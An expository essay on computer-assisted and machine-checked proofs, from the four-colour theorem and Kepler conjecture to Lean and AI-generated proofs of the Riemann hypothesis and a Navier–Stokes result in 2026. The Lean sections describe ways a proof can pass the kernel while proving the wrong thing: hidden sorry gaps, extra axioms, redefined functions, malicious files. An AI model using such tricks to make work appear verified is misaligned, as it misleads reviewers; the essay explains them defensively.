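A proof is surveyable if a person can read it through and check it as a whole. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, use the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check every step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. A reader who checks 300 pages line by line but cannot follow the overall argument has surveyed the proof only locally. The computer proof of the four-color theorem, the most famous of its kind, is surveyable globally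 but not locally.

### Kempe's mistake

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbours apart. As Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan was soon asking whether this is true of every map. (Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.)

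Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the one with the fewest countries. Leonhard Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe left that country blank. The other countries make a smaller map, so four colours are enough for them, and he only had to find a colour for the blank one.

If the blank country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is free. Suppose it has four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. The countries that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and blue countries alone form a chain. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the blank country. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one.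 Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts at the green neighbour then leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees green.

With five neighbours, one colour can appear twice, say blue. In the hardest case, Kempe removed blue from the neighbours with two swaps, blue with green around one blue neighbour and blue with yellow around the other. Each swap works by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map where one swap turns a green country blue and the other turns an adjacent yellow country blue.

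Kempe's proof is only a few pages long and was surveyable in every sense, but it was wrong, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. We don't know how many people carefully checked the case of five neighbours. Those who did could probably have passed most tests of understanding, since they could state the main idea and apply it to new maps. The idea was also a good one. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Heawood was reluctant to report the error partly because the argument was so elegant, and Kempe's swaps are still at the core of every correct proof.

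### How Appel and Haken proved the theorem

Kempe's strategy needs a list of arrangements of countries, called configurations. The list must be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of the configurations, and each configuration must be reducible, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it. If both conditions hold, no map needs five colours. Kempe's list failed only because he could not show that a single country with five neighbours is reducible, so his successors replaced that configuration with larger ones.

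Discharging is the usual way to show that a list is unavoidable. *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024) credits it to Wernicke in the early 1900s and to Heesch, who made it systematic in the 1960s. For example, suppose exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map, counting the sea as a country, and every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with $d$ neighbours gets a charge of $6-d$. By Euler's formula, the charges always add up to 12.

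Now suppose that no country with five neighbours touches another country with five or six.

1. Each country with five neighbours has a charge of 1. Let it give a fifth of this to each neighbour, which leaves it with 0.
2. Countries with six neighbours start with 0 and receive nothing.
3. A country with seven neighbours starts with −1. At most three of its neighbours can have five neighbours themselves, because no two of those touch. So it ends with at most −1 + 3/5 = −0.4.
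4. Countries with more neighbours end up lower still.

No country has a positive charge, yet the total must still be 12, which is impossible. So every map of this kind contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each or a country with five neighbours touching one with six. Nobody could show that these pairs are reducible, so mathematicians turned to bigger configurations and more complicated rules for moving charge.

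A computer tests whether a configuration is reducible. The program lists every way to colour the ring of countries around the configuration and marks the colourings that extend to the inside without a fifth colour. Then it marks those that a Kempe swap can always turn into a marked one, however the chains outside the ring join up, and repeats this step until no more can be marked. If every colouring is marked, the configuration is reducible.

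Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used rings of up to 14 countries. A ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings, not counting those that differ only by renaming the colours. Appel and Haken finished in 1976, after more than a thousand hours of computer time, with a list of 1,936 configurations that they later cut to 1,482 (some accounts give 1,476). About two thirds of the configurations passed the test just described, and the rest needed a more complicated one.

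People also did much of the work. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) reports 487 discharging rules and describes how Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped check configurations by hand. Appel remembered that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

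### Later versions of the proof

In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) announced a simpler proof, which they published in full in 1997. It uses the same strategy as the earlier proof, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, but still needs a computer.

In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that making the proof more intelligible and convincing would require using the computer more. He hoped for a single run of a program that somebody had proved correct. In 2005 Georges Gonthier achieved something close to this with the proof assistant Coq, whose small kernel checks every step. His version covers both the computer's calculations and the argument around them, and it removed the remaining doubts about whether the theorem is true.

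It did not make the list of cases any more meaningful. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gave another proof with 2,822 configurations, all of which pass the simpler test for reducibility. A proof from 2026 needs 8,202. Lists of 633, 1,482, 2,822 and 8,202 configurations can each be used to prove the theorem, so no particular list can be the reason why four colours are enough.

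The practical purpose of the 2026 proof is to colour maps faster. The 1997 proof gives a method for colouring a map with $n$ countries in about $n^2$ steps, because it finds one reducible configuration (a place where the map can be shrunk) at a time. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that every large map can be shrunk in many places at once, which gives a method that takes about $n \log n$ steps. For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

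Inoue and colleagues want people to read and understand their argument, but they don't expect anyone to look at the file of configurations, which only the programs need. The programs also have to sort more than $2^{100}$ possible neighbourhoods into groups, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Inoue and colleagues say they use a computer when its code is easier to understand than the same case analysis by hand. A reader can therefore follow the procedure without following every step the machine carries out. Readers have to trust the execution, because nobody has turned this version into a formal proof and the calculation is much larger than the one Gonthier formalized.

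Mathematicians can explain the strategy and use discharging to prove other theorems, and the team behind the 2026 proof is now trying its techniques on maps drawn on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. But they can't explain why the search succeeds. Nothing in the strategy guarantees that a finite, unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists, and the only known reason to think that one does is that computers have found several. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas, who had helped simplify the proof, still described the theorem in 1998 as "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't use a computer.

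### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts Appel and Haken's proof has to change their idea of what mathematics is. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, his argument goes like this:

1. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, is surveyable, and can be written out as a formal derivation.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and could be written out formally, but it is not surveyable, because no one could do the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
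3. Trust in the computer fills the gap. This trust depends on empirical facts, such as whether the machine works properly, so running the program is a kind of experiment.
4. People therefore know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, and it is the first theorem of which this is true. Mathematicians must either reject the proof or admit experiments into mathematics.

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it rests partly on experience. They had usually classed all mathematical knowledge as a priori. Tymoczko concluded that some of it is a posteriori, and that theorems are not always more certain than the results of natural science.

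Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. Tymoczko's argument depends on the claim about checking every step, but much of its appeal comes from the feeling that nobody has grasped the proof. Appel and Haken knew why their steps were enough to prove the theorem. Tymoczko admitted that a complete printout of the calculations would be of little use to human mathematicians.

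### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. Most people cannot follow a good mathematician's proofs, but that does not make them a new kind of proof, and the same should be true of a proof that only a computer can follow. If we worry that the machine made a mistake, our worry is about whether the proof is correct. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, similarly separates whether something is a proof from how confident we can be that it is one.

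Teller's reply works well against Tymoczko's claim that the concept of proof has to change, but less well against his claim that our knowledge is partly empirical, since we still need some reason to believe that the proof exists. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that this reason is partly empirical but denied that this is new, because someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on her eyesight, memory and concentration.

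Long human proofs also require trust in other people. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but a gap remained until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Anyone who used the classification in the meantime was trusting other people's mistaken belief that the proof was complete.

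In 1998 Tyler Burge defended the traditional view in a different way. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof remembers that she proved a lemma yesterday. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on that memory without testing it, unless she has reason to doubt it. The lemma rests on yesterday's reasoning, not on a fact about her brain. He treats Appel and Haken's computer as a similar aid to reason. It did the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster, so they could know the theorem a priori even though they might have been mistaken.

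The analogy depends on Appel and Haken knowing what their program was doing at each stage. It would not cover a neural network trained on examples to label configurations as reducible, because nobody could say what reasoning the network had done. Even for ordinary programs, a critic might object that people trust computers only because of long experience with them. Burge's defenders can answer that this experience shows that a machine can do our reasoning for us but is not a premise of that reasoning, and it is unclear what would settle the dispute.

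Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, given the theorem's history. Kempe's proof was surveyable but wrong. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked details of Appel and Haken's proof and found an error, which started rumours that the whole proof had failed. Appel and Haken replied that the error did not affect the result, and described a routine for correcting mistakes of this kind.

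A proof can therefore establish that a theorem is true even if no person can check every step. Readers can also check every step of a proof without understanding it, as Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes shows. They understand more when they grasp how the steps fit together, which they can do for the proof of the four-colour theorem up to the point where the computer search begins.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

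Some results consist almost entirely of a search. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that they can't. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but not those from 1 to 7,825.

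The result for 7,824 is easy to confirm, because a computer can check a given colouring in a second. For 7,825, someone has to rule out every colouring, and there are $2^{7825}$ of them, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions. It saves work by deducing colours from those already assigned. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. If the program reaches a triple that is all one colour, it rules out the starting assumptions. If it can deduce nothing more before that happens, it picks another number and tries both colours.

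The work went as follows:

1. They removed triples that could never cause trouble. If a number belongs to only one triple, for example, it can always take whichever colour keeps that triple mixed. This left 3,745 numbers to colour.
2. Swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference, so they fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples.
3. They split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers.
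4. The program split these again into billions of smaller cases and found a contradiction in every one.
5. A separate program checked the record of each contradiction, and also checked that the million cases cover all the possibilities.

The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processors. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate the proof.

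*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check by a program that had itself been proved correct. The check used a more detailed version of the proof, 389 terabytes long, and took more than seven years of processor time. It establishes the theorem if the list of conditions given to the solver correctly expresses the problem about triples. A person can examine whether it does, because the program that wrote the list has only 19 lines.

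### Whether there is anything to understand beyond the search

Edward Swart, who defended Appel and Haken's proof in 1980, argued that if it does not explain the four-colour theorem, then no proof that goes through all the cases explains anything. He pointed out that such proofs all have the same structure, whether a person can check the cases in their head or only a computer can check them all. But the number of cases matters to a reader, who can compare four cases and notice what they have in common but can't do this with billions. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information".

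They did find a partial explanation of why 7,825 is the breaking point. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have the same colour in every successful colouring. Four of these are enough to cause the conflict:

$$5180^2+5865^2=7825^2 \qquad 625^2+7800^2=7825^2$$

In every successful colouring, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other, so 7,825 can't have either colour. Anyone can follow this, and it is an improvement on "the computer found no colouring". But nobody can say why those four numbers have to be coloured that way, except by pointing to the search again. Nor could anyone predict from this explanation what would happen if we left 625 out of the problem, since some other conflict might take its place.

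Mathematicians understand more about an older result, van der Waerden's theorem, than about the one on Pythagorean triples. The theorem implies that if we colour the whole numbers from 1 up to a large enough limit with two colours, some six evenly spaced numbers must share a colour. Mathematicians have an ordinary proof that such a limit exists, and a computer search showed that the smallest is 1,132. That exact value may have no deeper explanation, but people understand why there is a limit. For Pythagorean triples, mathematicians had no general proof, so the search supplied both the limit and the only known reason to believe that one exists.

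So there may well be more to understand, namely why every colouring must eventually contain a triple of a single colour. Heule and colleagues ask whether a proof that people can read exists, or whether an enormous list of cases is the best possible. Logicians have theorems about the minimum length of proofs, but nobody has used one to rule out a short proof here. Heule and colleagues also think it conceivable that such a triple is eventually unavoidable for any number of colours, but that the proofs grow so quickly that the general claim is unprovable in standard mathematics. This is speculation, and their result does not settle even the case of three colours.

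### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%, of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations.

The overall plan is easier to grasp than the details. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof that reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to a small cluster around one ball. If the balls have radius 1, a neighbour scores 1 when it touches the central ball, with their centres 2 apart, and the score falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 2.52. The crucial claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12, which implies that no more than twelve balls can touch another ball of the same size. A computer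 lists all the patterns that a counterexample could have, and further calculations eliminate them one by one.

The referees spent years on the original proof. They surveyed the overall argument and became strongly convinced that the approach worked. Each detail they checked was essentially correct, but they could not check them all, and the proof appeared in full in 2006 without their complete certification.

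Hales had already started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a proof that computers could check starting from the axioms. According to The Indian Express, he estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. A computer takes about five hours to check the main argument and about 5,000 hours to check the hardest calculations, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities.

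Flyspeck resolved the referees' doubts about whether Kepler was right, but Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 proof the referees read was free of mistakes. The team rewrote the argument to suit the computer, dividing space differently and using far more automatic calculation. Along the way, they corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the most difficult part of the original text.

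## What a machine-checked proof tells its readers

Georges Gonthier and Thomas Hales both started from known proofs and used a proof assistant to remove the remaining doubts. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures before anyone understood the proofs. Readers could be almost certain that the theorems were true without knowing why. They also had to work out exactly what the computer had checked.

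### How Lean checks a proof

These proofs use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Mathematicians soon adopted it (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), and the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) now develops it.

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 5 has the type "whole number", and the word "hello" has the type "text". A function that counts the letters in a word takes text and returns a whole number, so it has the type text → whole number. If a programmer tries to count the letters in the number 5, a type checker rejects the program before anyone runs it.

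In Lean, every proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is a piece of code with that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that this number has it. Checking a proof therefore means checking types, which takes no insight.

For example, the theorem that Ann is an ancestor of Cleo looks like this in Lean:

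```
theorem ann_cleo (Person : Type) (A : Person → Person → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x y z, A x y → A y z → A x z)
    (a b c : Person) (h1 : A a b) (h2 : A b c) : A a c :=
  rule a b c h1 h2
```

The brackets contain the assumptions. `rule` is the general rule about ancestors, `h1` is a proof that Ann is an ancestor of Ben, and `h2` is a proof that Ben is an ancestor of Cleo. The theorem, `A a c`, comes after the brackets. The last line is its proof, which applies the rule to the three people and the two smaller proofs.

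The kernel is the part of Lean that checks this. `rule a b c` needs a proof of `A a b` and then a proof of `A b c`. Since `h1` and `h2` have those types, the result has the type `A a c`, and the kernel accepts the proof. If someone wrote `h2 h1` instead, the kernel would find a proof of `A b c` where it needed one of `A a b`, and would reject the code.

People rarely write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for the code. A badly written tactic can't get an incorrect proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The kernel also checks what an AI model produces, so nobody has to trust Claude to trust a proof it wrote.

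Readers do have to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof, and Lean has had bugs, like any other software. Programmers have written kernels in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

### Gaps and extra assumptions

In Lean, someone who doesn't have a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians could state it, put `sorry` where the proof should go, and then rigorously prove results that depend on it. This is very useful in a large project, but until somebody replaces `sorry` with a proof, mathematicians have shown only that those results follow from the conjecture.

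Readers can look for such gaps with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem relies on. A `sorry` shows up as an extra axiom. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) names the three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as one thing, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks a member of any non-empty collection, even if nobody can specify which one.

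An author can add any axiom to the standard three, including the theorem itself, which then has a one-line proof. So a reader needs to compare the list of axioms the proof uses with the standard three.

An assumption can also be part of the theorem's statement, where `#print axioms` doesn't list it. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) has 110 theorems in Lean, all of which use only the standard axioms. But some of them assume facts about primes in their statements, and two of those facts follow from a stronger version of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper explains this, but a reader who only ran the command wouldn't learn of it.

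### Statement fidelity

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel can't check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim. In the ancestor example, it would accept the same code if `A` stood for "is taller than".

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much there is to check even in a short statement. It concerns the zeta function, which is

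$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

for complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ is off by less than $\sqrt{x}\,\log x/(8\pi)$ once $x$ is above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

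Mathlib, the mathematics library built by Lean's users, contains a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind it. Here is the formal version in parts, next to ordinary English.

| English | Lean |
|---|---|
| For every complex number $s$, | `∀ (s : ℂ)` |
| if $\zeta(s) = 0$, | `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` |
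| and $s$ is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, | `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` |
| and $s$ is not 1, | `(_ : s ≠ 1),` |
| then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. | `s.re = 1 / 2` |

A reader has to know that `ℕ` starts at 0, so `-2 * (n + 1)` starts at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The clause about 1 prevents that assigned value from affecting the hypothesis.

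The meaning of the formal Riemann hypothesis depends mostly on `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines elsewhere. If a dishonest author redefined `riemannZeta` as a function that always equals 1, the statement would look exactly the same, but it would be trivially true and have a very short proof, because that function is never zero.

Lean users were already worried about such tricks in December 2025. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, people immediately found many ways to cheat it. Others wanted to test Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes an agreed target, and to think about how to write the targets before anyone needed them.

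Honest authors can make similar mistakes. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a project called FormalSLT. The theorem is about random quantities, which we can think of as a player's winnings in a fair game. Before each round, her expected winnings are zero, and she learns her actual winnings when the round ends. The formal version mistakenly required her winnings to be known before the round. If she already knows what she will win, and her expected winnings are zero, she will win exactly zero. So the theorem covered only games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything, and the kernel accepted it. The developers later corrected the definition.

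Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and compared each with its informal source. The two did not match in 110 cases. The mismatch rate across Lean projects as a whole is probably much lower, because the researchers had searched the projects' histories for signs of mistakes. They then tested six AI models on the same cases. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right about 83% of the time, whereas always answering "no match" would have been right 56% of the time. The reference answers may themselves contain errors, because an AI model judged each case first and a person reviewed only those where its judgement was uncertain.

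Checking a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. The main theorem of a project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results, but a reader needs to examine only 14 of them to know what it means. In August 2026 Claude began a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It finished in eleven days, and the proof is about 14 million lines long. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Fermat's theorem is about adding powers of whole numbers, so almost anyone who knows the notation can confirm that this line is right.

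### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published no conventional paper, only Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read 1,000 lines every day would need

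$$\frac{17{,}374{,}215}{1{,}000 \times 365} \approx 47.6 \text{ years}$$

to get to the end. One of the independent kernels, con-leche, got through the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes.

The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, a group that supports the Mathlib library, backed a joint statement from the developers of Lean and Mathlib certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) goes through that record item by item. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently rebuilt the library and all got the same proof file.

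| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The code might not compile, or might compile only for its author | Sutherland and many others compiled all 175,187 files |
| The proof might contain a gap or an extra assumption | They searched for `sorry` and new axioms, found none, and confirmed that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel might have a bug | They ran four other kernels, which all accepted the proof |
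| Malicious code in the files might interfere with the checks | They checked an inert copy of the proof, separate from the original files |
| The theorem might only look like the Riemann hypothesis | They compared it with Mathlib's version using two tools, and read Mathlib's definitions themselves |

Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. If this means that they can never accept a proof of a false statement, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those formal proofs must use assumptions beyond Lean's logic. The guarantee is still valuable, but it depends on those assumptions.

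Another check gives good evidence that the formal statement has the right meaning. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Someone had already formalized the step from the hypothesis to the inequality, and volunteers combined it with Alpöge's proof to get a proof of the inequality, whose statement involves only divisors, logarithms and a well-known constant. If Mathlib's zeta function had been defined wrongly and had no zeros, it's hard to see how anyone could have derived the inequality from it.

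A few runs had not finished when Maier wrote on 22 November. Lean's own kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking a single export of the whole proof. No check had rejected anything. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The library also contains a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to the Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions, which this proof doesn't cover, so someone who read only the theorem's name could easily overestimate what was proved.

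### What Alpöge could explain

thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints much of Alpöge's note, including his brief account of the main idea. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar theorem in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity. The polynomial $x^3$ and its first two derivatives are zero at 0, so it has a zero of multiplicity 3 there. A nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity. If we can build a polynomial of degree 100 that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point satisfying some condition, there can be at most ten such points. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a better bound.

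Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and a number such as 7 can't be differentiated, so Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. He credits Claude with suggesting a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts.

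That states the main idea, which is one test of understanding, but Alpöge did not claim to pass it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, based on a summary Claude had written, "might make zero sense". It also reports that he thought the Lean code should settle any doubt. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions, as one area he had not mastered. He said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

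Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". They were much like the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof, except that they had the entire argument. Some thought Alpöge should have waited until he could explain it, a disagreement that is part of an older debate about what mathematics is for.

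Alpöge had written that an ordinary-language version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he would not inflict it on anyone. Newspapers repeated the figure, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said it surprised him more than the proof did. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking. He also admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

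### Shorter proofs and longer explanations

Two days after Alpöge's admission, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions of the proof, both written by Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines and the more readable one about 300,000. Both prove the same main theorems as the original and have passed several independent checks. At 1,000 lines a day, the compact version would take two and a half months to read. The length of the original was therefore a poor measure of how much there was to understand.

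According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument, and much of the rest built up known mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers had tried deleting everything the main theorems didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the result never compiled. Sernau instead had the definitions written out in full, which gave one long, flat proof. He looked for ways to simplify that proof, then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

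The kernel makes this kind of rewriting unusually safe, because anyone can immediately check that a shorter version still proves the theorem. But when Sernau's team released the code, no mathematician had read all of it, and no paper came with it.

Other people tried to explain the argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used several AI models to write an account of it. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, his account breaks the main argument into 15 steps. The version dated 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked proofs that people could easily follow for several intermediate results. Two attempts to reconstruct the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI models also did much of the work on these, and nobody independent had yet reviewed them in full.

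A team at the University of Zagreb produced another. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten summaries had appeared within a day of the release, but covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. The main technical idea, a construction called the theta tower, was much deeper in the proof. Several dozen AI agents took four days to extract it, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track.

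The team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the proof's key steps, though the code did not mention them. A reader needs this kind of information to connect a proof with what she already knows, but a kernel can check the proof without it.

Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician can now read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. He believes there is a shorter, more elegant proof that would show why the hypothesis is true, and says mathematicians agree that the existing proof doesn't fit that description.

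On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to another family of zeta functions. Someone who checked the code found that it compiles and uses exactly three extra axioms, all of which the company had declared. These are supposed to be published theorems that nobody has formalized yet. Until a person confirms that each axiom matches the published theorem, the kernel's check shows only that the new result follows from the axioms.

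### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had announced a comparably famous proof on 8 September 2026, and that one came with a paper. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always do so, or whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time.

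About ten thousand AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and found a case in which the equations blow up. Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the blow-up happens when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, whereas most people who mention the problem mean the version without such a force. The Clay Institute's official description includes both versions, and its alternatives (C) and (D) concern blow-up with a force. So even in plain English, "OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem" can mean different things. The company said it would not claim the prize.

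OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and the Lean code. Mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Many of those who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people could hardly understand and keeping too much secret. OpenAI had announced three days earlier that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but the company gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists.

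Part of the difficulty is that readers of such a paper have nobody to ask. A mathematician stuck on a colleague's proof can write to him and often get an answer in a few lines. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and no person did the reasoning. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* relays Terence Tao's remark that for the Riemann hypothesis there is at least a human author to consult, even if that author can't yet answer every question.

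The Lean code was supposed to assure readers that the paper was worth the effort. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the code with the paper in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published on 6 October 2026. They concluded that the code does not faithfully translate the paper, so it can't guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

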